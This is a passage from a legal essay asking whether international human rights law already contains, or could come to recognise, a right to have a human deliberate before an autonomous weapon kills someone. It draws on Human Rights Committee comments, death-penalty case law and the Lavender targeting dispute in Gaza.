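The UN General Assembly can act by majority. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a further text by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly's discussions are broader than those in Geneva. The 2023 resolution affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons along with humanitarian law, whereas the Geneva group dropped its reference to human rights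 law.

Governments that want a treaty could also write one on their own. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with landmines in 1997, after the same Geneva convention had failed to produce a ban. Rauf thinks some states are increasingly prepared to try this again. Their treaty could include human rights law and even a right for individuals. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one.

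### What a right would add

Suppose border guards leave a sentry gun on automatic overnight and it kills a man crossing a field. There is no armed conflict, so neither humanitarian law nor the Geneva elements apply, but the right to life does. This is the simplest reason for wanting a right. However, it depends partly on where governments happen to be negotiating, because a state can also impose duties on its police. The UN standards on police firearms are already written as duties.

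The difference between a duty and a right matters after the man's death. If the guards have only broken a duty, the ministry may discipline them or a prosecutor may charge them, but both may prefer to do nothing. If he had a right, his family could bring the case themselves, demand an investigation, ask for the gun's records and seek compensation, even against the government's wishes. They might not have to prove that a human guard would have spared him, since the wrong would be the lack of a human decision. They would still have to prove that lack, which is easy with an automatic gun and much harder when somebody pressed a button.

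Claims of this kind also produce evidence, because a ministry can keep its own weapons reviews secret but must usually explain what happened when it defends itself in court. A few cases might therefore improve the reviews and training on which the duty relies. They might also make officers more concerned with recording that they deliberated than with deliberating.

A right can also be harder for a government to escape than a duty under an arms treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced they were leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, and the Human Rights Committee maintains that states that join it cannot leave. More than 170 states belong to the Covenant, including Russia and the United States, so a claim based on it would not depend on whether a government had signed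 an arms treaty.

In practice, a right to bring complaints helps least against the two governments that have most resisted a treaty. The United States has never allowed individuals to bring complaints against it before the Committee, whose findings no court enforces anyway. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so the European Court of Human Rights cannot hear complaints about anything it has done since. A family in Kharkiv or Mosul might therefore have a strong claim but no effective way to pursue it. People whose governments obey their courts would gain much more, and for them the most likely danger is an armed police robot rather than a foreign army.

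States can accept a duty to use human judgement and also recognise an individual right. If a treaty imposed that duty and a commander ignored it, the resulting killing would be unlawful, and the victim's family could argue that it was also arbitrary and so violated the right to life under the Covenant. The treaty would provide the standard for judging that claim. Without such a treaty, the family would have to show that the right to life already requires a human decision. If it does not, states would have to create the new right by agreement, and it would depend on their consent, as an arms treaty does.

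## Does existing law already contain the right?

The family of the man the sentry gun shot at the border has no treaty on autonomous weapons to rely on. They would have to argue that his right to life, which most states accepted long ago, already entitled him to have a human decide whether to shoot. This would be easier for them to argue than for the family of a soldier killed in war, because the border guards were not at war and so the stricter rules for policing apply.

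### One person at one moment

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar effect, but it lists the purposes for which a state may use deadly force: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and putting down a riot or insurrection. The force must be "no more than absolutely necessary".

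In *General comment No. 36*, its 2018 interpretation of the Covenant's right to life, the Human Rights Committee says police must follow the UN standards on firearms and may not shoot an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent threat to others. The text of the European Convention on Human Rights looks more permissive about escapes, but in 2005 the European Court ruled against Bulgaria because a military policeman shot dead two unarmed conscripts who were running away.

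Suppose a police officer meets a man with a kitchen knife in a stairwell. Whether force is necessary depends on whether he is about to hurt somebody. Whether it is the last resort depends on whether she could talk to him, step back or shut a door between them. Whether a shot would be proportionate depends on how grave the danger is. All three answers change if he drops the knife, so nobody could have settled them in advance. The rules therefore require a judgement about this man at this moment, which the UN standards of 1979 and 1990 assign to "law enforcement officials". All such officials were people at the time, so the wording leaves open whether a machine could take their place.

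The European Court also examines what happened before anyone fired. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in 1988. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the three were unarmed and had no bomb with them. The Court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, mainly because the planners had made too little allowance for the chance that their information was wrong. It also criticised the soldiers' "reflex action" in shooting to kill.

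*McCann* would help the family at the border because it makes the planning of an operation part of the test. The state could not excuse itself by showing that the gun had worked as designed. But the judges assessed how much care the authorities had taken overall, and a government might reply that it had tested the gun thoroughly and put up warning signs. The family would still need to explain why such care cannot replace a human decision.

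### What the Human Rights Committee wrote about autonomous weapons

In paragraph 65 of its comment, the Human Rights Committee tells states to consider how their weapons affect the right to life. It gives the example of "the development of autonomous weapon systems lacking in human compassion and judgment", which it thinks raises "difficult legal and ethical questions" about that right, including who would be legally responsible for the weapons' use. It concludes that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, "unless it has been established" that using them would comply with Article 6 and other applicable international law.

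Paragraph 65 puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but does not prohibit the weapon if the state meets that burden. The Committee did not specify who has to be convinced, or say that conformity with Article 6 requires a human decision. Shany and Shereshevsky compare the result to a weapon review whose outcome remains open. Shany was the Committee's rapporteur for the comment, and Heyns was a member at the time. Since two of the best-known advocates of human control took part in the drafting, the lack of a clear requirement is unlikely to be an oversight.

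The Committee went further in 2020. In a general comment on peaceful assembly, quoted by Human Rights Watch, it wrote that weapons that can kill demonstrators without meaningful human intervention after their deployment "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Four years earlier, Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN investigator for freedom of assembly, had written that officers policing a crowd must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". UN experts have probably come no closer to recognizing the right in existing law. But both statements cover only crowds, and an officer can control the trigger without thinking about the person in front of her.

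General comments also do not bind states as a treaty does. Governments and courts take them seriously because the Committee's job is to interpret the Covenant, but a government can dispute the Committee's interpretation, and several did during the drafting of the comment on the right to life.

### Human Rights Watch's case from the police rules

Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the tests for police use of force. A robot might recognize a gun, but tone of voice, facial expression and body language are harder to interpret, and an officer can draw on her own human experience to understand them. A person facing a robot might not know how to behave and might look threatening without meaning to. An officer can also end a standoff by appealing to someone's reason or feelings, and she can take a prisoner. The report considered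 a machine unlikely to do either. It added that even hardened troops may refuse to fire on their own people, a risk that a ruler with robots would not face.

The 2025 Human Rights Watch report repeats most of this and considers newer technology. Companies now sell software that they say can spot weapons on video, but it may misjudge the context. For example, peaceful demonstrators may wear gas masks or helmets, carry mock weapons, and push and shove. The report also predicts that biased training data will make machines more likely to see people from racial minorities or people with disabilities as threats.

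Both reports argue that the law requires judgement, that machines lack it, and that a killing by a machine would therefore be arbitrary. They are right about what the law requires. The claim about machines is partly a forecast, and the 2025 report hedges it in places with phrases such as "at least at this point". If a machine learned to read a standoff as well as a good officer, this argument would no longer apply. Both reports also accept that human rights law does not require compassion as such, although they think compassion helps officers comply with it. That would leave the argument from dignity, which the reports also make but which does not come from the police tests.

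The tests even favour a machine in one respect, because it has no life to defend. Many police shootings are in self-defence, but a robot could wait for the man with the knife to come closer when an officer might lawfully have fired. A police force that sent a robot into the stairwell might therefore find it harder to show that a fatal shot was necessary, unless the man was threatening somebody else.

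### The precedent of the mandatory death penalty

The family's best precedent is the Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 806/1998* (2000), a decision on Eversley Thompson's complaint about his death sentence. A court in St Vincent and the Grenadines had convicted him of murdering a four-year-old girl, and the law required the judge to sentence every murderer to death. The majority held that carrying out the sentence would be an arbitrary deprivation of life.

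The government had argued that the penalty was proportionate because it applied only to murder, the most serious crime known to law. The majority objected that the sentence depended "solely upon the category of crime" and took no account of Thompson's circumstances or those of the offence. His right to ask for a pardon did not remedy this, because the executive weighs many other considerations when it decides on pardons and does not review the case as a court would.

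Lord Colville complained in dissent that the majority had reached its conclusion without assessing the circumstances of the man or the crime. That is why the decision helps the case for a right to deliberation. The majority did not need to find that a judge with a free choice would have spared Thompson, and given what he had done, a judge might well have sentenced him to death anyway. The sentence was arbitrary because nobody had been free to weigh his case. The family at the border similarly wants to show that the killing was wrongful even if a guard would have fired.

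Regional bodies reached the same conclusion. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reasoned that states must treat people as individual human beings, above all when deciding whether to take their lives. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights then held that Trinidad and Tobago's law on murder violated the ban on arbitrary killing because it prevented courts from considering the individual circumstances of the accused and the crime. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights has ruled against Tanzania on similar grounds. By 2018 the rule was settled enough for the Human Rights Committee to include it in its general comment.

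The reasoning applies quite well to a gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line. Whoever set up the gun decided in advance what would happen to everyone in a category, as the legislature in St Vincent did. Lieblich calls this bound discretion. The Committee's view of pardons also suggests that a supervisor's power to switch the gun off isn't enough. Like a governor who may grant a pardon, she can save someone who crosses the line, but nobody has to consider his case before the gun fires.

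The precedent is harder to apply to a more capable weapon. A court considers an offender's character and history because they affect what he deserves, but when police shoot a man to stop him killing a hostage, the relevant facts are how dangerous he is and whether there is another way to stop him. A machine might measure these in each case and so take the relevant individual circumstances into account. The death-penalty decisions establish that somebody must consider the individual, but nobody asked whether a machine could do it, because the judges in those cases were all human.

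The same general comment contains an argument for fixed rules. The Committee treats unpredictability as a sign of arbitrariness, and it forbids states from basing death sentences on vague provisions whose application depends on discretionary considerations that nobody could reasonably foresee. A defender of autonomous weapons could say that software is at least predictable, but the Committee wants both clear limits on when the state may kill and a decision on the individual within those limits.

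A court that followed these decisions could therefore condemn the simple sentry gun without creating a new right. To condemn a weapon that assesses each person, it would also have to hold that only a human can give the consideration the right to life requires. Paragraph 65 would lend some support to that holding, but no court would be obliged to adopt it.

### Killing by status in war

The death-penalty reasoning is hard to apply to war, because the law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers for belonging to a category, whatever they are doing. If killing "solely upon the category" were always arbitrary, a soldier who shot an off-duty enemy cook would violate the right to life, even if she aimed the rifle herself. Members of armed groups are somewhere between soldiers and civilians, and lawyers dispute how regularly a member must take part in the fighting before soldiers may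 attack him at any time.

In its general comment on Article 6, the Human Rights Committee insists that the article continues to apply in war, but accepts that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law and other applicable rules is "in general, not arbitrary". The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. The Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) reports Shany as explaining that practices consistent with humanitarian law would not necessarily all be consistent with human rights law. Another member welcomed the clarification. Neither the two members nor the general comment gave an example of a killing that would be lawful under humanitarian law but arbitrary under human rights law.

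The duty of precautions seems a more promising basis for requiring a human decision. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The drafters clearly had people in mind, and an army that sends out a weapon it can't contact has given up the chance to cancel the attack if the facts change. Still, a gunner cannot recall a shell either, and the duty requires only what is feasible. Jensen and Schmitt would add that people can plan and decide before they launch the weapon.

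Even if the duty of precautions requires human judgement during the attack, the person must judge whether the target is military and how many civilians may die, not whether to spare a soldier whom she may lawfully kill. Such a rule would benefit a farmer whom the software mistakes for a fighter and a soldier who has just put up his hands, but an ordinary enemy soldier would gain nothing from it except perhaps a delay.

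### Filling the gap with principles of humanity

Supporters of the right can try to fill this gap with the Martens clause, which invokes the principles of humanity in cases that treaties don't cover. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where governments could not agree on every rule of war. Shany and Shereshevsky think it could support a requirement of human control, because no rule clearly allows or forbids autonomous weapons and the freedom to spare an enemy is part of humanity in war. They admit that lawyers dispute the clause's legal effect.

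They also suggest bypassing the clause and relying directly on the principle of humanity. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice relied partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" when it held that Albania had a duty to warn ships of a minefield in its waters. But hardly anyone would deny that a state should warn ships about mines it knows of, whereas governments openly disagree about whether a human must decide on each attack.

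The dispute over the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting is a warning about this method. The ICRC wanted to limit the force that soldiers may use even against lawful targets. Under the guidance, for example, soldiers should not kill an unarmed fighter they could safely capture. No treaty rule contained such a limit, so the ICRC derived it from the principles of humanity and military necessity. W. Hays Parks, a veteran American military lawyer, called that part of the guidance "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect" in the title of his response. In 2013 the legal scholar Ryan Goodman defended a duty to capture or wound where possible, and Schmitt replied that the law contained no such duty.

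Shany and Shereshevsky note that influential states also rejected the ICRC's proposed limit, even though the ICRC has more authority in this field than any other humanitarian body. The limit would have had little effect on ordinary battles, because soldiers under fire can seldom take prisoners safely. A right to deliberation would affect many more attacks, so governments that resisted the ICRC's limit are unlikely to accept such a right on the same basis.

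A second danger, according to Shany and Shereshevsky, is that armies can also appeal to general principles. Military necessity is as old and as vague as the principle of humanity. If lawyers may use humanity to create new limits, a government may use necessity to justify acts that no rule clearly forbids, such as bombing a militant group's financial assets or refusing to let relief supplies through. Civilians might then lose more than they gained.

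Shany and Shereshevsky think their proposal is easier to defend than the ICRC's because it rests on something nobody disputes, that the law of war permits killing but does not command it. That premise is sound, but it does not establish their conclusion on its own. Having permission to do something does not require deciding each time whether to do it, so an army could decide once, in advance, to use its permission against every lawful target. To explain why the army must keep the question open until the last moment, they rely on their idea of humanity, which is the disputed part. They would themselves prefer states to write a specific rule.

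### Which body of law governs a question nobody foresaw

Shany and Shereshevsky's more original proposal concerns lex specialis, the principle that the more specific law prevails. Lawyers need this principle only when they cannot reconcile two bodies of law, and Shany and Shereshevsky argue that humanitarian law and human rights law do not conflict here. In their view, humanitarian law neither supports nor opposes a requirement of human control, because its drafters did not foresee weapons that would raise the question. Human rights law does bear on the question, since it protects dignity and forbids arbitrary killing, so it would be the more specific law on this point.

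They compare this with privacy. Humanitarian law contains very little about personal data, so scholars argue that human rights law should govern how armies collect and use it, even in wartime. If an army records the faces of everyone at a checkpoint, for example, it makes sense to apply the law that has rules about such records.

The comparison is not very close, because humanitarian law has many rules about who may kill whom. A government could argue that humanitarian law's targeting rules are complete, so whatever they do not forbid is allowed. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice also held that humanitarian law determines what counts as an arbitrary deprivation of life in combat. On that reading, Article 6 has no separate wartime meaning from which to derive a requirement that a human decide. Human Rights Watch, which wants the weapons banned, accepts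 much the same view, writing that arbitrary killing in war means killing that is unlawful under humanitarian law.

Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the Court was not considering a case in which humanitarian law has no rule, and that the Committee has since called the two bodies of law complementary. The argument is respectable, but they raise serious doubts about it themselves. Lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions in combat. Paragraph 65 contains questions that it does not settle, so it is uncertain whether human rights law requires human control at all. Other considerations can also count under the right to life, and a weapon that followed the rules of war much better than soldiers might be lawful without human control. They also do not know whether states would accept any of this.

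Their proposal is more likely to succeed away from the front line. During a long occupation, soldiers run checkpoints and make arrests much as police do, and human rights law already carries more weight. The Human Rights Committee applies the police standards to soldiers doing this work. An autonomous gun at a checkpoint would therefore raise almost the same questions as the gun at the border.

### Victims abroad

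States owe Covenant rights only to people within their territory and subject to their jurisdiction. The Human Rights Committee includes anyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is under the state's power or effective control. That covers people abroad whose lives the state's military activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The crew of a drone above a foreign village has power over whether a man there lives, even though he can go where he likes and the crew does not control him in any ordinary sense.

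Governments objected to this while the Committee was drafting the comment. According to the Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018), the United States opposed any application of the Covenant abroad and argued that it covers only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction. France and Norway thought the Committee was going further than the European Court, and Austria and the Netherlands urged it to stay within that court's standards. Germany worried about treating a state's mere effect on someone as jurisdiction, particularly in rescues at sea. Shany proposed a narrower formula about power over persons, but Heyns and another member insisted on keeping the reference to the enjoyment of the right to life, which remained in the final text.

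The European Court has changed its approach to jurisdiction over attacks abroad. In *Banković* (2001), it refused to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them. In 2021 it held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people in the combat zone during the five days of fighting with Georgia in 2008. But in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for its attacks across Ukraine up to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. The judges stressed the scale and planning of the invasion, so the ruling may not help the family of someone killed in a single drone strike.

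### What relatives can demand

Thompson's lawyer obtained a stay of execution about fifteen minutes before the prison was due to hang him, and the Committee could still call for his sentence to be commuted. The target of a weapon has no such opportunity, so any remedy will come after his death and mostly go to other people.

The right to life already gives relatives substantial protection at that stage. The Human Rights Committee requires states to investigate potentially unlawful killings independently, promptly and thoroughly. States should let the next of kin take part and submit evidence, and tell them relevant details of the investigation. Investigators should establish why the state's forces targeted a particular person, on what legal basis, and what procedures they followed before, during and after the killing. If the state violated the right to life, it owes full reparation, including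 compensation where appropriate. Even if the killing was lawful, the lack of information may violate the relatives' own right not to suffer inhuman treatment.

A family can use these duties to find out whether anyone made a decision, even if the law does not require one. If the state answers that the gun matched a shape to a stored profile, a court has to consider whether that is an adequate reason for killing somebody. The Committee also accepts that a state can violate the right to life by putting someone in serious danger without killing him, so a man who escaped the sentry gun could complain on his own behalf.

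In war these duties are weaker. Members of the Human Rights Committee first discussed requiring states to disclose their reasons for attacks unless compelling security considerations prevented it, but several governments replied that nobody could explain every targeting decision in a large battle. According to the Committee's record, Shany suggested adding "where possible", and one member objected that this would leave out autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence. The Committee finally wrote that states "should, in general" disclose their criteria, which leaves a family in a war zone with little to enforce.

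Human Rights Watch argued in 2014 that even a proper investigation might find nobody to hold responsible. A commander may have been unable to foresee what the weapon would do, and US law generally protects defence contractors from lawsuits over a weapon's design. This is a problem for criminal trials and for claims against companies. It matters less for a human rights claim, which relatives bring against the state, because they do not have to prove that a particular officer or engineer was guilty.

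### Four routes to recognition

The Human Rights Committee could recognize the right by interpretation. It has left the question open for weapons in general but has taken a clear position on demonstrations. It could extend that position to all policing without contradicting anything it has written. Extending it to combat would be harder, since the Committee would have to explain why a killing that complies with the law of war is still arbitrary. It would also be asking states to accept a rule they have repeatedly failed to agree on.

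A court could establish the right through a ruling. The European Court treats its Convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning develops with changing conditions, and the death-penalty decisions offer reasoning it could follow. No international court appears to have ruled yet on whether a killing was arbitrary because a machine selected the target. The first such ruling is more likely to concern a police robot or an automated border gun than a battlefield weapon, because the evidence would be easier to obtain and the state could not rely on the law of war. The right might then develop case by case, as the rule on mandatory death sentences did, although each case could begin only after someone had been killed.

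States could avoid that by writing the right into a treaty. Løvold reports that the instrument now planned in Geneva still has no settled legal status. Any treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

A customary rule would also bind other states, except those that persistently objected while it was forming. Such a rule exists only if states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. Many armies keep a person involved in most attacks, but often for reasons of policy or because their weapons need an operator. States have also used weapons that choose their own targets, from sea mines to armed drones, without accepting that each death required a human decision. Human Rights Watch reported in 2025 that at least 129 countries wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Some may think a treaty would only confirm existing law, but asking for a new rule lets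 opponents argue that existing law does not already contain it.

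## Can deliberation be turned into a legal test?

A family that persuaded a court that the right exists would still have to show that the state had breached it. Almeida and colleagues tie moral decisions to the human capacity to hesitate, but hesitation has faults as a legal standard. It happens in a person's mind, where a court cannot measure it. No fixed length of time would suit both a soldier in a doorway, for whom a second is long, and a staff planning a week of air strikes, for whom an hour is short. Hesitating also doesn't make a killing lawful, since a soldier may wonder all night whether to shoot a prisoner and still commit murder in the morning. And requiring soldiers to hesitate could endanger them, because an opponent may fire while they wait.

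### Hesitating and deliberating

Suppose a police marksman has watched a hostage-taker through a window for an hour. She has listened to the negotiators, asked who is in the next room and decided to fire only if he raises his knife. When he raises it, she fires at once. She has deliberated far more than a recruit who freezes for three seconds and then empties his magazine, but a law that required hesitation would condemn her and acquit him. Requiring deliberation instead would reverse both verdicts, because she weighed the case and could have held her fire until the last moment.

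Deliberation is also a mental event, so changing the word does not remove the problem of proof. But courts routinely judge mental events. In many American states, one form of first-degree murder requires that the killer premeditated and deliberated, and juries infer this from evidence. In *People v. Anderson* (1968), California's Supreme Court looked for evidence of planning, a motive and a manner of killing that suggested a preconceived design. By these criteria, a man who bought a rifle, drove two hundred miles and waited behind a hedge has deliberated, even if he denies it.

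The same body of law shows that it is harder to settle how long deliberation must last. In 1963 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a first-degree murder conviction, reasoning that no time is too short for a wicked man to form a plan to kill. If an instant of thought is enough to send someone to prison for life, a government will argue that it is enough for an officer at a screen. The burden of proof would also differ. A prosecutor has to show that deliberation took place, whereas the family of a dead man would have to show that it did not, and the army would hold nearly all the evidence. A workable test would have to make the state prove that somebody deliberated.

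People can deliberate and still kill unlawfully, but this is a weak objection to the right. A fair trial can convict an innocent man, yet we do not conclude that trials are useless. The right would add a condition to the rules that protect civilians and prisoners, without excusing anyone from them. The danger of delay is a more serious objection, because careful thought takes time however the law labels it.

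### What courts already examine

In the law of war, the standard for proportionality is the judgement of a reasonable commander. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018), an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, says that an expected benefit counts as a military advantage if a reasonable commander in similar circumstances would consider it one. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar standard to General Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Judges can answer that question without knowing what the attacker actually thought.

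The Oslo article infers that a human being must make an assessment somewhere, because otherwise there would be no assessment to judge as reasonable. The law does not restrict who or what carries out the attack, which could be a dog or a dolphin, but applying words like "excessive" requires a commander's judgement. In a campaign for control of the air, software may predict better than an officer whether a given missile will put an airfield out of action, but the commander still has to decide whether the airfield matters more than the enemy's radar. The article leaves open when in the process a human must make the assessment.

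This standard measures how good a decision was, not whether anyone thought about it. Suppose an officer approves forty strikes unread, and a reasonable commander with the same information would have ordered all forty. The officer may have neglected her duty to verify the targets, but the strikes would still be proportionate. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, trace disagreement about such cases to the wider dispute over whether the law of war regulates only effects or also requires human evaluation. Even if the law does require human evaluation, the reasonable commander need not consider whether to spare an enemy soldier.

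A duty to give reasons comes closer to showing whether somebody thought about a decision. The council refused the woman a grant because she earned €31,000. A letter with only the words "income above limit" would suggest that the clerk applied the limit automatically. An explanation of why her son's care did not change the outcome would show that someone read her application. But officials can write reasons after deciding, or paste the same paragraph into every letter.

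An attacker in combat can hardly notify the target beforehand, but an army could write down its reasons before it fires and show them to a judge later. Israel's Supreme Court came fairly close to requiring this in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. The court required the army to have well-founded information about a civilian before attacking him for taking part in the fighting, and to follow the attack with a thorough, independent investigation. An army could manage this for a few dozen planned killings a year, but with hundreds of strikes a day, officers would soon be copying their reasons from one file to the next.

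The European rule on automated decisions most directly addresses people who merely click to approve a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation now contains the right against solely automated decisions that Lieblich cites from the 1995 directive, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorized by law. According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

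Two courts have applied this. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the staff's role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications they had. Later that year SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

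By that reasoning, a program that scores people as suspected fighters would be making the decision if officers nearly always followed its scores. But the regulation does not cover national security, and police work falls under a separate directive with a weaker rule. Where the regulation allows automated decisions, its main safeguard is that the person affected can ask a human to review the decision, which would be too late if the person had already been killed.

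### A candidate test

The following test is a reconstruction. Nobody has proposed it as a whole, but its elements appear separately in the literature. A killing would satisfy the right if:

1. an identified person decided on the attack;
2. she had information about this target, and not only about a class of targets;
3. she had enough time to examine that information;
4. she had the authority to refuse and a practical way of doing so;
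5. she decided close enough to the attack that the important facts were unlikely to have changed;
6. a record from the time shows what she saw and what she decided.

The requirements of time, information and accountability come from Asaro, who would also require suitable training. Perišić insists on the power to reject a target, and Heyns insists on closeness in time. The reason for keeping a record comes from Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, who think the law requires armies to be able to trace a weapon's effects back to the people responsible.

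The test measures the opportunity to deliberate. If one of the first five elements is missing, a court can find a breach without asking what anyone was thinking. If all five are present, it can presume that the person deliberated unless the evidence shows that she ignored the information she had. The law does not have to set a minimum number of seconds, because a judge can ask whether anyone could have read the file in the time available.

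Authors dispute most of these elements. Armies divide decisions among many people, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac find it unclear whether responsibility for using an autonomous weapon lies with one of them or with several. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, as legal objects tied to identified legal persons. That would help a victim's family find someone to sue, but a legal person can be a company, which cannot deliberate in Asaro's sense.

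Schmitt and Thurnher would accept information about a class of targets if the weapon is reliable enough, but Asaro would not. For a legal test to allow artillery, "this target" would have to include a particular gun position or group of soldiers.

Shany and Shereshevsky would drop the requirement of enough time because they consider a formal power to refuse sufficient. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, thinks that time matters but need not come during the attack. She argues that training can speed up a soldier's quick reactions but not slow, reflective reasoning. She therefore proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions people leave for their medical care in case they can no longer speak for themselves. Officers would watch a simulation of the weapon, slowed down if the weapon is fast or sped up if it is slow, and then specify what it may do. The medical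 comparison is limited because officers would be giving instructions about strangers rather than about their own bodies.

How soon before an attack the decision must be made depends on how quickly the facts change. American law treats search warrants this way. A federal warrant lapses after 14 days at most, and a judge may find the information behind it stale much sooner if the police are looking for something easily moved, like drugs. An authorization to attack could also lapse, within minutes if the target is a man in a street and perhaps after days if it is a bunker.

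### A ship's gun and a hunting munition

A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second may come over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship, which leaves the crew about 80 seconds to respond. The Phalanx gun fires only in roughly the last mile, when about five seconds remain. Nobody can deliberate in that time, but the missile carries no one, so the right to deliberation would matter only if the gun might hit a person.

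During an exercise in the Pacific in 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's reach. The officer could therefore have deliberated about the decision that mattered, which was to let the gun fire. A captain who checks the radar picture before she switches the gun to automatic, and switches it off when friendly aircraft approach, satisfies the purpose of the test. Devitt's directives suit this kind of defence well, because few objects that fly at a warship at high speed have people inside.

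They work much less well for a munition that searches for targets for hours. Suppose an officer launches one at six in the morning against air-defence radars in an area forty kilometres across. At eleven it finds a radar truck and dives, killing the three soldiers inside. We know who the officer was, she had all night to think, and there is a record of the launch. But she knew nothing about this truck, and by eleven her information about the area was five hours old. If she had no radio link to the munition, she also could not have called it off. The attack fails the test, even though the truck was a lawful target.

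The attack would probably pass if a scout had just seen the truck and the officer had confined the munition to two square kilometres for ten minutes. It would also pass if the munition sent her a picture before diving and waited for her approval, provided she had time to look at it. But Schmitt and Thurnher's objection about severed links applies to this second case, because armies couldn't carry out some of these attacks when the link was cut.

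### Twenty seconds for a name on a list

The best-known example of hurried approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a program of that name which marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people. One source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. The army did not require officers to check why the program chose someone or to look at the raw intelligence, although they knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

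If this account is right, the approvals fail the test. An officer can check in twenty seconds that a target is male, but not whether he belongs to Hamas. If a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking their sex would have saved only the women. Yet the approvals would meet Shany and Shereshevsky's requirement, because the officer could formally have refused.

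The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a 2024 reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people to attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. An army that did all this would come close to passing the test. But the IDF was mostly describing its rules, while Abraham's sources were describing what they did, so both could be telling the truth.

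The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor based on anonymous interviews with 24 soldiers and officers. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (i24NEWS, 2026), a military official who had not seen the whole film said the interviewees had worked only in the first of seven targeting stages. According to the official, a separate intelligence officer then verifies the analysts' material, planners choose the weapon and timing, and lawyers review the plan. An operational commander then approves, restricts or rejects the strike. There is another check just before the attack and a review afterwards.

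This is a serious answer, because the test requires only one person to deliberate. If the commander examined each case properly, it would not matter much that an analyst had spent only 20 seconds on it. But the commander relies on information from the earlier stages. He may think hard about how many neighbours will die and never ask whether the man is a fighter, because he assumes that intelligence officers have already established this. Shany and Shereshevsky warn that commanders can rely too much on intelligence officers as well as on machines. A court would therefore have to find out who, if anyone, checked the man's identity, and how.

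The two sides also disagree about numbers. According to the army's reply, reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026), an interviewee in the film claims that the army allowed 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and 200 in one on a senior commander. The army says it never automatically authorized fixed numbers. The official who spoke to i24NEWS thought the interviewee had probably confused permission with a threshold above which a more senior officer must sign off. The difference matters because a fixed allowance would be bound discretion, whereas a threshold sends the hardest cases to someone with more authority.

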